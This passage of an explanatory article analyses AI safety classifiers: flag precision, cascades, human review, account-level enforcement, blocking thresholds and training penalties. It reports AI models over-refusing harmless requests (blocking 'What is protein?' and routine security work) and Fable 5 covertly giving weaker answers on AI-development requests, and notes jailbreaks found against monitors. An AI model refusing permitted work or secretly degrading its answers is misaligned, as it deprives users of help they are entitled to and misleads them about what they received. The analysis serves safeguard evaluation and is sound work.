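At the running example's 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags daily. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% in the running example.

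Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flags were right, so the PPV cannot be calculated. If one exchange in 10,000 were a violation, the PPV could be at most 20%, and at one in 100,000 it could be at most 2%. Requests for serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are probably very rare, so most of these flags could well be false.

The new system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than that of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for this study. Their table of results lists the 0.073%, but they compare the new rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, which suggests that the flag rate fell by almost nine-tenths. Two intermediate versions had lower rates than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

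The clearest gain is that the final system needs only 3.5% of the computing power of the rebuilt older one. It may also miss fewer attacks. Testers hired to get past the safeguards found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate they would have found about four, so the difference is encouraging but could be due to chance.

The researchers also checked whether the probe and the second classifier made the same mistakes. On attempts to get harmful answers, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. These results are good evidence that the probe and the classifier tend to miss different violations.

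However, they raise the PPV only if they also wrongly flag different harmless exchanges, which this comparison did not test. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The final flag rate is so low that the second classifier must have rejected most of the probe's false flags, but chemists' requests may still account for a large share of those that remain.

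### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of first stage, in which a fast classifier picks out any message about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, even if it seems harmless. A slower language model called a safety reasoner then compares the content with a list of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk categories. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra.

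Filtering by topic saves a lot of computing but improves the PPV much less. Suppose such a filter removed all the everyday exchanges in the running example and let through every exchange close to the policy, including all the violations. The classifier would avoid 49,000 false flags but still raise the other 51,000, so the PPV would rise only from 0.94% to 1.8%. The exchanges that pass the filter are the hardest to judge, so telling research from misuse is left mostly to the reasoner.

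The filter makes it practical to use a reasoner. GPT-5.6's reasoner is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reads a written policy and applies it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that the model can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate. A model that reasons about a policy is therefore not always the better second check.

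For the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. If the classifiers detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the answer continues, so a false alarm at the first stage means a short wait for the user.

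OpenAI also trains its classifiers separately from the model's training to handle dangerous biology requests safely. It does this "to decorrelate our safeguards", which should make them less likely to fail together. That is sensible, but OpenAI does not report how often the model and the classifiers still fail on the same requests. The system card gives the monitor's recall on difficult examples but not its precision, so readers cannot tell how many of the blocked answers were harmless.

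An earlier version of the design came with fuller figures. For ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that could carry out tasks on the web, OpenAI published both measures for each stage:

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biological help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The 73.7% figure means that about a quarter of the messages the topic classifier escalated were not about biology, and the rest were not necessarily harmful. The reasoning monitor's 64.7% precision comes from a deliberately difficult test set, which included borderline cases and violations that an earlier version had missed. Violations were almost certainly far more common in that set than in live traffic, so the monitor's precision in use could be much lower.

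Each stage misses some dangerous exchanges, and the losses add up. If the topic classifier passed on 96% of dangerous exchanges and the monitor caught 83.8% of those, the pair would catch about 80%. The real figure could be higher, because the topic classifier should easily recognise openly dangerous biology as biology, and the monitor's test was unusually hard.

### How many flags people can read

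If people made the second check instead, they would have far too much to read. At a minute each, the running example's 100,940 daily flags would take about 1,680 hours, or 210 eight-hour shifts. A reviewer would come across a real violation about once every 106 minutes. If the first stage escalated 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe does, the company would need almost 1,150 shifts a day. Long conversations would probably take more than a minute each, and having two people read every flag would double the work.

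A good second classifier makes human review practical. If it sent reviewers 1,855 flags a day, they could read them in about four shifts, and nearly half would be real violations. If a weaker classifier kept 20% of the false flags, reviewers would need 43 shifts, and about 24 of every 25 flags would be false.

### Why reviewers miss rare violations

People also become worse at catching things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of trials. People missed 7% of the targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

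Those two conditions resemble the two queues in the running example. Violations make up 0.94% of the first classifier's flags and 46% of the flags that remain after a good second classifier. If reviewers missed 30% of the violations in the unfiltered queue, they would confirm 665 of the 950. If they missed only 7% in the filtered queue, they would confirm 795 of the 855. The company would catch 130 more violations even though the second classifier discards 95, and reviewers would read about a fiftieth as many flags. The miss rates come from a laboratory task, so the real gain could be smaller or absent, but a filter that discards some violations does not necessarily reduce the number that reviewers catch.

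*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and American airport security officers show the effect too, not only untrained volunteers. Studies of X-ray baggage screening partly explain why. When threats are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each bag and decide more quickly that it is safe, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes.

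*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best summary of the evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. They behaved like a classifier with a higher threshold, missing more targets but raising fewer false alarms. The shift was not reliably smaller for experts than for novices.

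The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens the habit of answering "no". Reviewers of AI conversations seldom get immediate feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. In some experiments, people sorted items one at a time into categories with no clear boundary. As one category became rarer, they began to put items in it that they would previously have left out. Deciding whether a violent story breaks a policy seems closer to this task than to spotting a knife in a suitcase. Reviewers who see few real violations might therefore start confirming borderline cases, adding false positives rather than misses.

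The research leaves other doubts about human review of conversations. Most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues found used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. The experiments also had people search pictures rather than read text, so the results may differ for conversations. A company could test its own reviewers by mixing known violations into their queue at different rates and counting how many they miss.

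Remedies for missed rare targets have been disappointing. Wolfe's group tried several, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped: inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and giving feedback on each answer. This also increased false alarms, as lowering a threshold would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding extra test cases to breast screening was no better than having each scan read twice. Adding known violations to a review queue is therefore more useful for measuring how many violations reviewers miss than for helping them miss fewer.

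Boredom may be part of the reason reviewers miss rare violations. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the misses at low prevalence to wandering attention. If the same is true of reviewers, shorter sessions might help, but the company would need more reviewers.

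### Combining flags from one account

A company can also combine flags from the same user. One flag is weak evidence, but eight in a week can be strong evidence if they are independent.

Suppose the 10 million daily exchanges come from 500,000 users with 20 each, or 140 each per week. Suppose also that 700 of these users commit all 7,000 of the week's violations, ten each. Over the week, a harmless user would get 1.4 false flags on average, while a rule-breaker would get about 11 flags, mostly true.

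If false flags were spread randomly among harmless users, only about 46 of them (one in 10,800) would get eight or more in a week. Nearly all the 700 rule-breakers would get that many, so an account with eight or more flags would have a 94% chance of belonging to a rule-breaker, whereas a single flag has only a 0.94% chance of being right.

But some users get more false flags than others. Suppose instead that all the harmless exchanges close to the policy come from 2% of harmless users, such as toxicologists, who discuss nothing else. The classifier's average false-positive rate is still 1%, but it wrongly flags 25.5% of what these users write. Each of them would get about 36 false flags a week. Almost all of these roughly 10,000 users would reach the limit of eight, and the chance that an account reaching the limit belonged to a rule-breaker would fall from 94% to about 6.5%.

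A higher limit would make this worse, because the toxicologists get about three times as many flags as the rule-breakers. The toxicologists' flags all have the same cause, so the thirtieth provides almost no information beyond the first. The company would learn more by having a reviewer read a few flagged exchanges, or by comparing the account with others that discuss the same subject.

Counting flags also does little to catch someone who breaks the rules once. If 7,000 users each committed one violation in the week, only about four would reach eight flags. The method suits harms that take repeated attempts. OpenAI expects someone trying to build a biological weapon to need help with many steps, and its automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. A user with several accounts is harder to catch because each account has only some of the flags.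 For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI took measures against people who used several accounts this way, and included biological threat experts in its reviews of suspected users.

OpenAI may send GPT-5.6 accounts that reach a set level of risk to a more thorough automated review, and sometimes to a person. It can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or close the account. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Vetting helps because a researcher's identity and employer are evidence from outside the conversation, so the classifier's mistakes don't affect them.

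A single account may also carry messages from many people, such as all the customers of a business that builds an app on OpenAI's models. With 1,000 harmless customers, each having 20 exchanges a day, that account would collect about 1,400 false flags a week at the running example's error rates. OpenAI therefore lets such businesses attach an identifier for each customer, so that it can count flags per person and restrict one customer without cutting off the others.

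## When a flag should block an answer

Blocking every flagged answer will stop some violations and turn away some harmless users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the PPV and on how much each outcome matters.

Let p be the probability that a flagged exchange is a violation. Blocking a harmless exchange has a cost, C, and blocking a violation prevents some harm, H. On average, blocking the exchange prevents p × H of harm and costs (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile if p × H is the larger of the two, which gives a threshold for p:

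block if p > C / (C + H)

If preventing one violation is worth nine false blocks, the company should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. If it is worth 999, the threshold is 0.1%. The company can set the threshold by estimating the ratio of H to C, without putting a monetary value on either.

In the running example, the classifier raises 99,990 false flags and 950 true ones, or about 105 false flags for each true one. A company that blocks every flagged exchange accepts this ratio, even if no one there has calculated it. Blocking them all does more good than harm on average if preventing one violation is worth more than avoiding about 105 false blocks. That number seems acceptable for keeping bomb-making instructions from someone who would use them, but far too high for stopping an insult.

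H is often smaller than the harm the violation would do, because the user may reword the request or find the answer elsewhere. If only one correct block in five prevents the harm, blocking is justified only when preventing that harm is worth at least about 526 false blocks. Blocking is more effective against someone who needs help repeatedly. OpenAI expects that frequent refusals would slow down a person trying to make a biological weapon, even if a few answers got through.

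### The least suspicious exchange

A company can gain overall from blocking every flagged exchange and still lose by blocking many of them. On the bell curves used earlier for the classifier's scores, a score right at the threshold is only 3.9 times as common among violations as among harmless exchanges. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 3.9 gives odds of about 1 to 2,600 that such an exchange is a violation, compared with 1 to 105 for the average flag.

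Suppose preventing one violation is worth 500 false blocks. Blocking an exchange is then worthwhile only if p, its chance of being a violation, is above about 0.2%. The average flagged exchange is well above that, at 0.94%, but one that barely crosses the classifier's threshold has only a 0.04% chance, so blocking it does more harm than good. The company would do best to raise the threshold until the least suspicious exchange it blocks has a 0.2% chance of being a violation.

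| Flagged exchanges | Violations | Harmless | Net benefit, in false blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the stricter threshold | 891 | 30,700 | +414,800 |
| Between the two thresholds | 59 | 69,300 | −39,800 |
| All | 950 | 100,000 | +375,000 |

Each day, the stricter threshold lets through 59 more violations but avoids blocking about 69,300 harmless exchanges. A company that looked only at the average would not notice that blocking this middle group did more than twice as much harm as it prevented. To find out, reviewers would have to audit many thousands of flags from just above the threshold, because only about one in 2,600 is a violation.

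Anthropic sets its thresholds low on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that its classifiers block because they have a small chance of being harmful. The cost rule supports this if H is large enough.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, a benefit the simple rule doesn't count. A disguised request may score lower than the original and still fall inside the margin. If attackers learn where the threshold is, disguised violations will collect just below it, and the violation rate reviewers measured there earlier will understate the current rate.

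### Which responses need the most reliable flags

Each response to a flag has its own C and H. The table illustrates this with invented values for how many false flags one correct flag is worth.

| Response | What a harmless user loses | False flags that one correct flag is worth | PPV needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Log the flag | A little privacy | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Show a warning | A moment's attention | 1,000 | 0.1% |
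| Fall back to a weaker model | Some quality | 200 | 0.5% |
| Refuse | The answer | 50 | 2% |
| Ban the account | The service, and perhaps saved work | 1 | 50% |
| Report to the police | Possibly an investigation or arrest | 0.11 | 90% |

With these values, the running example's PPV of 0.94% justifies logging, a warning or a fallback, but not a refusal, a ban or a police report. Another company could reasonably choose very different values, though it would probably rank the actions in much the same order.

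For a harsher response, H is only the harm it prevents beyond what a milder response would prevent. If a refusal already keeps the user from getting the instructions, banning the account can prevent only later attempts, and the user may open another account.

A more serious harm lowers every threshold in the table. If the harm were 100 times as bad, the PPV needed for a ban would fall from 50% to about 1%, which the running example almost reaches. Even then, checking the flags with a second classifier before banning anyone, as in the earlier cascade, would cut false bans from about 105 per correct ban to just over one.

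Fallbacks are a mild response only if users know about them. At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers, without telling users, to requests that seemed to be about developing frontier AI models. Users who got a weaker answer by mistake had no reason to rephrase the question or try another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports an outcry from researchers, some of whom called the policy sabotage.

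Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Within two days of the launch, it announced that these requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the classifiers' subjects at the launch on 9 June: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told the user. It considered this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

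The classifiers blocked almost everything related to biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that this was justified because misuse could be catastrophic. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Harmful requests are also hard to recognise, because legitimate research can involve the same work. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

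In the cost rule, H is huge for a catastrophic violation. If preventing one were worth 10 million false blocks, the company should block any request with more than a one in 10 million chance of being such a violation. Many virology questions might exceed that threshold.

Blocking answers to elementary questions is harder to defend on these grounds. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI. Any biology textbook contains the answer, so blocking it prevents almost no harm, and H is close to zero however terrible a biological attack would be.

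Anthropic's better argument is that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. A biologist whose question fell back to Opus 4.8 still had the best Claude model that had been generally available before the launch, and everyone else got a better one. Compared with a delay, the false blocks did fairly little harm, but that harm grows with each month that a better classifier would have been feasible.

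Security specialists also complained. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security veteran found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

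Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions caused some of the confusion. That figure is the share of all sessions that were flagged, and most of those sessions had nothing to do with security. The safeguards could therefore block nearly every session in a small field and still trigger in under 5% overall. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took the figure to be a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and reported seeing far more blocks on legitimate security work.

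The blocks also distorted benchmark scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes what happened when independent evaluators tested the model. In Anthropic's own apps a flag led to a fallback, but through the interface for developers the same flag led to a refusal unless the developer had enabled the fallback. Vals AI, a company that tests models, therefore published two sets of scores:

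| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, this difference moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions correctly after a block, so the classifiers blocked at least that share of a standard science test. With the fallback, the false flags hardly lowered the score. The overall index was almost the same with or without it.

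Fallbacks may reduce performance more on long tasks. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have been harder.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way round its cyber safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

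Under the cost rule, this was a poor trade if we count only direct harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so blocking Fable 5 from doing so prevented little harm. However, leaving the gap open might have kept the whole model off the market for longer, which would have hurt harmless users much more than some extra false flags.

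### What a fall in fallbacks leaves unknown

Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks over time and has since announced several large reductions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported reduction |
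|---|---|---|
| 7 August | New biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with looser cyber rules | Roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted biology from restricted biology, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could then ask about symptoms and lab results with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Before the change, some users' sessions had been stopping partway through a task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

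Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports an 85% cut in biology interventions again in September. This is probably the August cut rather than a second one, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the November figures. If they are comparable with the August ones, biology blocks are now about 9% of their level at launch.

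Far fewer harmless users are now losing answers, but the reductions alone don't show how many violations the classifiers miss. Suppose the company in the running example retrained its classifier and cut its flags by 85%, from 100,940 a day to 15,141.

| How the new classifier cut the flags | True flags | False flags | PPV | Violations newly missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| It dropped only false flags | 950 | 14,191 | 6.3% | 0 |
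| It dropped flags at random | 142 | 14,999 | 0.94% | 808 |

A graph of fallbacks would look the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, reviewers could read a sample of the 85,799 exchanges that the old classifier flagged and the new one let through. If they read 3,000 and found no violations, they could rule out random dropping, which would have left about 28 in the sample. By the rule of three, though, up to 86 violations a day could still be getting through. To bring that limit down to 10, they would have to read about 25,700 exchanges.

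Running both classifiers on a collection of known violations takes much less work. If the collection held 300 violations and the new classifier caught them all, its miss rate would probably be below 1% for violations like those. Anthropic did some version of this in August. It says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate.

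In September, Anthropic reported that its cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 caught every harmful example in its test of coverage and blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. That is good evidence of improvement, although once classifiers score perfectly, the test can't detect small differences between them. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

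Some of the fall in cyber blocks came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Flagging a request to search source code was correct under Anthropic's old rules but would now be a mistake. The number of flags can therefore fall even if the classifier is no better at telling violations from harmless requests.

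### Recall without precision for GPT-5.6

OpenAI published almost the opposite information about GPT-5.6, giving its monitor's recall but not its precision.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test set included borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. Recall on everyday violations could well be higher than on this set.

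If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer, then the prompt and answer checks miss many of the same cybersecurity conversations. Overall recall was 80.6%, but it would have been about 95% if the two checks' misses were independent.

These figures are compatible with almost any PPV. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the biology monitor's PPV would be 0.94% with a false-positive rate of 1%, but 49% with a rate of 0.01%. In the second case, blocking would be worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one violation were slightly greater than the harm of one false block.

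OpenAI also says that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. On the same traffic, correct blocks could have risen tenfold only if the earlier safeguards caught at most a tenth of violations. Otherwise, much of the increase must come from a broader definition of "potentially harmful" or from false flags. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards may hinder harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

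Recall on a fixed test set also overstates how well a classifier stops someone who is trying to get past it. In every round of testing GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. These techniques work across many harmful requests. The testers had far more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

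### Verified access

Some requests look the same whether the person asking is harmless or dangerous. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
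| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

A security professional's request for help breaking into a client's network falls into the high-risk category even if the client has given permission. Anthropic counts blocking that request as intended, not as a false positive, so its false-positive figures leave out many harmless users who lose an answer. The company says the difference between legitimate and harmful use for these requests is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A better classifier cannot determine that from the text if both kinds of user write the same thing.

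Verified access adds the missing information by checking who the user is. Anthropic's verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity both grant access to models with looser safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company recently expanded them and that organisations can apply through them to use Mythos. OpenAI runs similar programmes called Trusted Access for Biology Research and Trusted Access for Cyber.

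These programmes separate groups with different prevalences of violations. Suppose only one in a million exchanges from verified users is a violation. With the running example's error rates, blocking every flagged exchange would stop about 10,500 harmless exchanges for each violation. Under the cost rule, that would be justified only for extremely serious harms, so the company can sensibly apply a higher threshold to verified users than to everyone else.

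People outside the programme benefit only slightly. If half the harmless exchanges close to the policy moved to verified accounts, daily false flags on other accounts would fall from 99,990 to about 74,500, and the PPV of flags on those accounts would rise from 0.94% to 1.3%.

A dangerous person has good reason to seek verification and can do more damage once verified. Neither company relies on identity checks alone. OpenAI keeps monitoring verified users and still blocks the highest-risk help. Individual members of its cyber programme must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable models, which makes trusted accounts harder to hijack.

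Verification also favours people who belong to an institution. OpenAI's biology programme is for vetted organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may still face the same blocks as an unverified user. Individuals can, however, apply to its cyber programme.

### Penalising flagged answers in training

Developers can also use a harm classifier while they train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. A developer might subtract points from any answer the classifier flags.

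If the training prompts were a random sample of the running example's traffic, the classifier would flag 95 violations and 9,999 harmless answers per million answers, so about 99% of the penalties would fall on harmless answers. Developers can avoid this by adding more harmful prompts. If half the answers in training were violations, only about 1% of the penalties would fall on harmless answers.

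Whether wrong penalties make a model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) depends mainly on which requests are penalized. Suppose an answer earns one point for being helpful, a refusal earns none, and the classifier never flags refusals. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyday exchanges and 25.5% of harmless ones close to the policy. The table shows the average score for answering.

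| Points lost per flag | Everyday question | Harmless question close to the policy | Violation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.745 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 0.975 | −0.275 | −3.75 |

With a penalty of two points, the model does better by refusing violations and answering both kinds of harmless question. If the penalty is above about 3.9 points, such as five, the model does better by also refusing harmless questions about toxicology or crime fiction. It still does better by answering everyday questions until the penalty reaches 200 points, even though almost half of the wrong penalties fall on these questions.

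False flags scattered thinly over all subjects mostly add noise to training, while the same number concentrated on one subject can teach the model to avoid it. A PPV of 1% (99 false flags for every correct one) therefore does not by itself teach a model to refuse everything. Rare violations also give the model little chance to learn what a violation is, since it receives only 95 correct penalties in a million answers.

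A model might also learn to avoid the words that set off the classifier without becoming any safer. If the company used the same classifier on live traffic, the classifier would miss violations that avoid those words there too. This is one reason to train a model's refusals separately from its classifiers, as OpenAI does for biology.

OpenAI's recent results suggest that over-refusal can rise sharply as a model becomes safer, but doesn't have to. The table shows results from OpenAI's tests of the models' responses to biology prompts, without the monitor.

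| Model | Safe responses to severe-risk prompts | Safe responses to dual-use prompts | Benign prompts over-refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe responses to the severe prompts fell from 10% to about 4%, while over-refusal doubled. GPT-5.5 kept almost all of that safety gain and over-refused far less. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples near the boundary between what the model should refuse and what it should answer, where earlier models had been weak. Over-refusal almost disappeared, but there was also what the company calls a slight safety regression.

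Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 also suggest a trade-off. According to its system card, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Neither company says how much of its training relied on penalties from a classifier, so we can't tell from these results whether false flags caused the over-refusal. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with penalties for every flag and one with penalties only for flags that reviewers confirmed, and comparing how often each refused harmless questions.
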